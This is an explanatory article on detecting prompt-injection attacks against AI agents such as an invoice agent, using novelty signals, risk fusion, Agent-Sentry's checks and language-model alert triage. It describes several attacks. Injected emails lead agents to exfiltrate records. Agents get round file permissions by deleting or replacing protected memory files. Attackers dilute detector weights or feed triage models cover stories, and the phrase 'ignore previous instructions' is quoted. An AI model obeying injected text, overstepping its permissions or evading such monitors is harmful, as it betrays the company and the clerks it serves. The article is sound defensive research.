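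In 25 of the 32 runs without an alert, the researchers had removed the malicious instruction, and in the other 7 the agent didn't carry it out. Any malicious script was still in the agent's folder in those 25 runs, so AgentSpy reacted only to what the agent did, not to what it had been given. Zero false alarms in 32 independent runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%, but these runs were repeats of only five tasks, so the uncertainty is greater.

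Another result from the same paper suggests that a strict allowlist would cause some false alarms in more varied work. The researchers examined 88 combinations of task and language model for which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In 8 of them, at least one run contacted a service irrelevant to the task, although no attacker was involved. An allowlist of only the necessary servers would have flagged those runs. An operator might welcome some of these alerts, since the agent didn't need the service, but an analyst would still have to spend time on them.

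AgentSpy missed the new Git remote because it permits changes inside the working folder. It would probably also miss a harmful note in the agent's memory if the memory file were in that folder. Tightening the permissions doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues tried to protect a memory file with the operating system's access controls, and tested six ways of altering it, including overwriting, deleting and replacing it. When they made the file read-only but left the agent as its owner, three of the six still worked, because the agent could delete or replace the file or restore its own write permission. Three stricter controls blocked all six but also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

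As with the detectors, a list of accounts, files and operations couldn't separate the approved update from the attack, because both came from the same account and changed the same file. The researchers suggest making updates a separate step, for example by sending them all through a trusted program that decides which to accept. The invoice agent could propose changes to its memory, and a clerk could confirm any that concerned bank details.

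A company can also turn a history into an allowlist. After somebody reviews the 413 categories in the invoice agent's history, the company could permit those and refuse everything else. This would work well for the 8 operations, because the agent hardly ever needs a new one and a refusal would rarely delay a supplier. But applying it to the 400 data sources would stop the agent about once a day, usually over a new supplier's folder. The company would do better to permit all supplier folders as a group and use the history to watch for unusual access within the group, such as the first time the agent reads one supplier's folder while handling another's invoice.

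## Combining first-time events with other evidence

A first visit to a folder is weak evidence that someone has hijacked the invoice agent. If the agent is then denied access to a database for the first time, and a few minutes later writes to a domain it has never contacted, an injection becomes much more likely. Signal fusion adds up weak signals like these about the same agent before the monitor decides whether to send an alert.

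### How risk builds up

Jérémy Canale tested a formula for this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a simulation study from November 2026. Each detection rule gives its signals a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the program reduces that score if the rule fires often:

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}.$$

Here $w$ is the signal's weight and $f$ is the number of times the rule fires per day. At ten firings a day, a signal counts for half its score. The program then updates the risk $r$ of the person, device or agent that the signal concerns:

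$$r \leftarrow 1 - (1-r)(1-w).$$

Each signal raises the risk by a fraction $w$ of the gap between the current risk and 1, so several weak signals can add up to a high risk, but the total never exceeds 1.

Suppose the company has 30 agents like the invoice agent. By the earlier estimates, each opens about 1.3 new data sources a day and uses perhaps one new API operation a year, so the data-source rule fires about 40 times a day and the operation rule about 0.1 times. If the data-source rule has a score of 0.5 and the operation rule 0.8, a new data source has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10 and a new operation has a weight of 0.8/1.01 = 0.79. An agent that does both has a risk of 1 − 0.21 × 0.90, or about 0.81.

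The program in the simulation raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two distinct signals contributed or one signal weighed at least 0.5. The new operation alone would meet those conditions, so the data source makes no difference in this case. Combining signals matters more when each is too weak to trigger an alert by itself. In the invented attack below, an injection sends the agent to the personnel database. After being refused access, the agent emails the attacker a list of unpaid invoices instead.

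| Event | Score $s$ | Firings a day $f$ | Weight $w$ | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent queries the personnel database (new data source). | 0.5 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The database refuses the query (new error type). | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| The agent emails an unknown domain (new destination). | 0.7 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The alert comes only with the email, so the monitor has to score that call before the mail tool runs it.

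The formula treats the signals as independent, but the refusal results directly from the query, so the table partly counts the same evidence twice. Using a version of the formula with a milder discount for frequent rules, Canale tried requiring signals from independent detectors. False positives fell from 290 to 78 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only from 62% to 58%. For the invoice agent, the monitor could count a refused call as one signal and use the higher of the two weights.

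The weights also depend on other activity in the company. If all 30 agents get a new tool on the same day and the monitor counts only that day's firings, $f$ for new operations rises to 30 and the weight drops from 0.79 to 0.20. The monitor can avoid this drop by leaving out changes that the operator registered in advance. An attacker could deliberately cause a similar drop by sending forty harmless emails that each lead an agent to write to a new domain, which would reduce the weight of the next new domain from 0.50 to 0.13.

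Old signals have to fade, or every agent would eventually reach the threshold. In the simulation, risk halves every six hours. When Canale varied this half-life, false positives rose from 9.7 a day at 1 hour to 120 a day at 24 hours. A short half-life suits an injection that does its harm within one run. It won't detect the earlier example, in which injected emails led the agent from a shared folder to salary records over several weeks, because the risk from each step is gone long before the next one. The quarterly comparison with a frozen history is a better check for such slow attacks.

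### Results from a simulated company

Canale simulated a company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The company had 200 people, 23 software services and 35 kinds of log, which recorded about 415,000 events a day. The 26 types of attack included stolen accounts, dishonest employees, unreviewed software and bulk copying of data. The simulation also included harmless events that resemble attacks, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

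The table gives averages over ten simulated 36-hour periods. For the last column, Canale sorted each method's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false positives exceeded ten a day.

| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Fusion with a milder discount for frequent rules | 62% | 290 | 10% |
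| Fusion with the formula above | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| The same formula with tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned fusion across linked people, devices and services | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The behaviour baselines are the closest of these to novelty scoring. They flag pairs that have never occurred before, such as a person and a new device, but they also flag unusual volumes, so the 56% isn't a rate for first-time events alone. They found more than half of the attacks, but an analyst with time for only ten false alarms a day would have reached hardly any of them.

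Fusion contributed 11 percentage points of the improvement from 7% to 63%. It combined the baselines with hand-written rules for suspicious actions, and those rules alone found 52% after Canale tuned them by adding exceptions wherever they fired on harmless activity. The discount for frequent rules was clearly important, however. Two versions that differed only in how strongly they applied it found about the same attacks in total, but one found 10% within the budget and the other found 49%.

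Fusion worked as intended on very faint attacks. In one experiment, each attack consisted of three slight anomalies involving the same person or service, a few hours apart. Fusion with the formula above caught 70% of these attacks, compared with 25% for fixed signatures.

The last row of the table shows the results when links between people, devices and services are included. A signal about one of them then also adds 40% of its weight to those it is connected to. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the links raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the infrastructure, but only from 63% to 66% for other attacks. A company could link an agent to the clerk who started its session and to any agents that receive its output. If an injected invoice agent passed a false note to a payment agent, signals about the invoice agent would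 then also raise the payment agent's risk score. The simulation stops this spread at anything with more than 150 connections. A company would also need to stop it at the accounts inbox and the order table, because nearly every agent uses them.

In one experiment, the discount greatly weakened a novelty signal. The first run of an unknown program was initially a good sign of malicious software, and fusion caught 70% of attacks that used such a program. Detection fell to 5% when employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day. Canale restored it to 93% by adding a classifier that examined the program file itself. The personnel query in the table of risks above has the same problem, since 40 harmless new folders a day leave it with a weight of 0.10. For an agent, a classifier that checks incoming emails for injected instructions might help in the same way, though it would produce some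 false alarms of its own.

These detection rates may not hold elsewhere, for several reasons. One person created the company, the attacks and the detectors, and none of the attacks was a prompt injection against an AI agent. All the logs and tables of device owners were available, which favours a method that combines sources. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after finalizing the rules, and tuned fusion found 22% of those later attacks, compared with 90% of the earlier ones.

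The results on real data were much worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 58 days of login records that include attacks staged by its own testers. The baselines' novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day on these records, because employees constantly log in to machines that are new to them. The formula reduces such a common signal to almost nothing. Fusion raised three alerts a day, none of them for an attack. Adding a neural network's score produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The login records were the only source, so there was little other evidence to combine with the novelty signals. An operator who logs only an agent's tool calls would have a similar problem.

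### Language models as reviewers

Fusion still left 33 false positives a day in a longer test with late data, staff changes and faint attacks. Canale then used a language model to triage the alerts, deciding which ones a human analyst would see. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some context, such as a person's role and usual working hours. It classified the alert as malicious, harmless or in need of review, and a "harmless" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

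Both models removed about 90% of the false positives. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, cut them from 32.7 to 2.7 a day, and the larger Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3. But fusion had detected 39 of 73 attacks, and flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of those (44%), while Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). The share of all attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and to 37% with Gemini 4.

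That could still be a reasonable tradeoff for a company whose analysts would otherwise approve most alerts unread. But the analysts see a short queue of mostly real alerts and have no reason to suspect that attacks are missing from it, so someone should regularly reopen a random sample of the alerts that the model closed.

Removing context about roles, working hours and known devices reduced the share of attacks that survived review with flash-lite from 30% to 21%. For an agent, the most useful context is probably the request that started the session. This fits Snowflake's experience that authorisation, rather than technique, separated real cases from harmless ones.

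A triage model also reads text that attackers can write. Fixed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" hardly ever changed a verdict, but plausible stories worked better. Canale had a second language model act as an attacker that could edit certain fields, such as a program's name or the reason given for an emergency login, and try again after seeing the verdict. In one successful attempt, the attacker used a program name to claim that a reliability team had authorised a debugging session for an urgent repair. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any manipulation, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the remaining attacks after one attempt, and that share was the same after four.

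Real attackers can rarely see the verdict, so those rates may be too high. But an attacker can use an injected email to make the agent itself repeat the cover story. If the triage model accepts the agent's explanation that a supplier asked for the staff records as part of an audit, it may close the alert. It's safer to give the triage model the original request and the logged calls, and to mark anything the agent wrote as unverified.

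Canale's recommended system limits what Gemini 4 can decide. Rare and severe signals and all alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 go directly to analysts. The model reviews the other alerts and can close one only if it gives a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, this system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, compared with 17.8 without the model. Of the 127 attacks it detected, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and the model closed none of the alerts for the other 25. In three new periods, it closed the alerts for four attacks. The improvement also depended on the attacks being familiar, since the whole system found only 17% of those whose types were absent during tuning.

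### Agent-Sentry's three checks

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, is more directly relevant to the invoice agent because they tested it on AI agents with prompt injections. It puts each action through up to three checks, stopping at the first conclusive one, rather than adding up scores over several hours. Only calls that change something, such as sending an email or making a payment, count as actions. Agent-Sentry would therefore let the personnel query through unchecked but check the email that carries the data away.

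Agent-Sentry first checks the structure of the agent's calls. It instructs the agent to report where each argument came from, for example the user's request, the company's contact list or an outsider's email. Because the agent may be wrong or hijacked, the system compares some of these claims with the text of the supposed source. It then looks for unusual patterns in the order of calls and the origins of their arguments.

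The researchers built two versions of this check. One uses eleven hand-written detectors, several of which respond to first-time events. One detector warns if the current action has never followed the previous one in a harmless run, and another warns if an argument comes from a tool that has never supplied it before. A single warning was too unreliable, so the system searches labelled runs for combinations of at least two detector results. It blocks an action if the matching combination occurred only in attacks, allows it if the combination occurred only in harmless runs, and sends it to the second check if the combination occurred in both. If no known combination matches, the action goes ahead, so a first-time event alone never blocks it.

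The other version is an XGBoost classifier that uses 17 measurements, such as the share of arguments that came from outsiders. It estimates the probability that an action is malicious, allows anything below 0.33, blocks anything at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest on. Both versions need examples of harmless runs and of attacks, which the operator of a new agent would have to stage.

The second check is an allowlist of argument values from earlier harmless runs, such as recipients, account numbers and file references. An action passes if its values are on the list and come from a trusted source. The source requirement matters in one test, where a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event and an injection makes it try to email Lily White. The agent has emailed her legitimately in other tasks, so her address is on the list and would have a novelty score of zero. But this time the address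 came from content that outsiders can influence, so the action goes to the third check.

That check is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the user's request, the proposed action, the origin of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from the untrusted sources. The user didn't ask the agent to email Lily White, so the judge blocks the message. If a user says "pay the bill" and the agent finds a new account number in the bill, the judge should allow the payment, because the user requested it and bills ordinarily contain account numbers. It should block the payment if the number comes from a sentence that tells the agent to use a different account.

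This distinction doesn't help against a forged invoice. The researchers acknowledge that the judge won't reliably catch one that looks real but contains the attacker's account number. Comparing that number with the supplier's verified bank details would protect better against this attack than any of the three checks.

### How well the checks work together

In its main results, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. These results come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks for coding, shopping and everyday errands. Sequeira and colleagues give the figure for harmless runs as 95.1% in the abstract and 95.4% in the introduction. They don't explain the difference, but it amounts to less than one of the 126 harmless runs.

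More importantly, both figures come from a test in which Sequeira and colleagues fitted the rule-based version to the same runs they tested it on. They did this to make the comparison fair to two other defences, whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. But an operator needs to know how the system handles runs it has not seen. The researchers also tested this, and they created a larger collection, Agent-Sentry Bench, with 3,299 harmless and 2,081 attacked runs.

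| Test | Version of the first check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs for fitting and testing | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% or 95.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, separate runs | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, separate runs | XGBoost | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Fitted on Agent-Sentry Bench, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
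| Fitted on Agent-Sentry Bench, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | XGBoost | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench, separate tasks | Rules | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench, separate tasks | XGBoost | 96.8% | 96.4% |

On separate runs, the rule-based version stopped about 13% of harmless work rather than 5%. On a benchmark with different kinds of request, the system stopped 21% or 36% of harmless work, depending on the version. The paper attributes this to requests that left more details for the agent to find in outside documents, and to harmless runs containing sequences of tools that the system had never recorded. The second is a common problem with relying on past behaviour. XGBoost's result on the first two benchmarks also suffered from a shortage of examples, with as few as 11 harmless runs for one agent.

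The next table gives each check's share of the final decisions on Agent-Sentry Bench.

| Version of the first check | Decided by structure | Decided by the allowlist | Decided by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Rules | 54.0% | 15.0% | 31.0% |

With XGBoost on Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge handles only 3.1% of decisions. The paper emphasises this figure, but it doesn't apply to the headline result, which used the rules.

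A check's share of decisions also doesn't show how much it improves accuracy. On Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as many as the complete rule-based system, and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, compared with 89.3% for the complete system. The first two checks mainly saved time on this benchmark. The judge took about 1.2 seconds per action, or 2.4 seconds for a typical run, while the complete XGBoost version added an average of 0.07 seconds.

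The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions, though. With a simpler prompt that included an instruction not to be too suspicious, the same model allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. The earlier checks never interpret the text of an email, so an attacker can't influence them through its wording. This makes them useful even where they add little accuracy in a favourable test. The paper gives results for each check but not for each detector, so the contribution of first-time events is unknown.

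### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection applies a similar idea to whole sessions. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes the service, which was in private preview in September 2026. After the statistical scan and the language model's review of unusual sessions described earlier, the service can also check individual tool calls and their arguments.

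In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same listing tool repeatedly until it has copied the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks a rule. The first stage flags the session because of the many repeated calls, and the language model identifies systematic copying. The report rates the case as critical with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting the user's access to the tool.

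Novelty scoring would miss this case because the agent only repeats a familiar operation. Adding it to the first stage would help with the opposite case, such as a single query to the personnel database in an otherwise ordinary session. Google Cloud lists indirect prompt injection among the threats the service covers, but its documentation doesn't mention first-time events as a separate signal and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Without such figures, an operator can't tell whether 95% of the sessions given a 95% probability of being harmful actually are. In Canale's simulation, the fusion formula's scores ranked alerts well, but as probabilities they were about as inaccurate as guessing 50% every time.

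The service analyses logs separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't stop the call it is analysing. A developer can have the agent's software fetch the findings and block later calls if the severity and probability exceed chosen limits. Blocking later calls would have ended the copying of the catalogue partway through, but it would be too late to stop a mail-forwarding rule that takes effect with a single call.

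### Matching the response to the risk

A monitor doesn't have to choose between stopping the agent and doing nothing. It can respond in four ways:

- **Record:** the call goes ahead and the event enters the log without an alert.
- **Hold:** the call waits while a slower check runs, such as a language model that compares it with the user's request.
- **Ask:** the call waits until a clerk or analyst approves it.
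- **Block:** the monitor refuses the call and ends the run.

The choice should depend on the possible harm as well as the risk. The table below shows one way to combine the two for first-time events, using the invented risks from the start of this section. Its limits are illustrative, and a company would have to adjust them using its own harmless calls.

| Risk after the event | Easy to undo and stays inside the company | Exposes confidential data | Hard to undo or leaves the company |
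|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Record | Hold | Hold |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Record | Ask | Ask |
| 0.7 or more | Ask | Block | Block |

Accessing a new supplier's folder has a risk of 0.10 and can do little harm, so the monitor only records it. The personnel query has the same risk but could expose confidential data, so the monitor holds it. If the language model finds nothing in the clerk's request that calls for staff records, the monitor asks the clerk about the query. These steps separate two events that the novelty score and the fusion formula don't distinguish.

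A first email to an unknown domain has a risk of 0.50, so the monitor asks a clerk about it. Across all 30 agents, the company's clerks would have to answer about four such questions a day in total. In the three-step attack, the earlier signals have already raised the risk, so the same email reaches 0.81 and the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks a new mail-forwarding rule, which reaches 0.79 on its own. This would rarely disrupt legitimate work because the agents hardly ever need a new operation.

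Holding a call is practical because most checks are fast. In the simulation, fusion took about 5 microseconds per event, and the language models took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. An agent that makes 220 calls a day can wait that long for a few of them. A person may take hours to review a call, so the agent should be able to continue with other invoices while it waits.

Canale compared automatic and human responses to the 73 simulated attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the language model's verdict triggered the response, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the workload to 6 reviews a day, but the company contained only 17 attacks because the model had closed the alerts for many of the others. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity, such as an engineer's emergency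 work. Canale assumed the human delays, so the exact times mean little.

Automatic blocks therefore make the most sense for single calls that are rarely legitimate and very harmful when they aren't legitimate. Blocking one email delays only one supplier, whereas shutting down the invoice agent delays all of them. A language model's verdict that an action is harmless could be enough to release a held call when the risk is low, but it should not be enough to cancel a block or a question to a clerk.

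The question to the clerk should state facts from the log, such as "The invoice agent wants to send a list of 212 unpaid invoices to a domain it has never written to. Did you request this?" It should not include the agent's explanation, because the author of the injected email could influence the wording. Questions about bank details or staff records should go to someone outside the session, because a supplier could have persuaded the clerk by phone that the request is genuine.

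After a block, the operator should set the injected email aside for an analyst and process the remaining invoices in a new session, so that the email is no longer in the agent's prompt.
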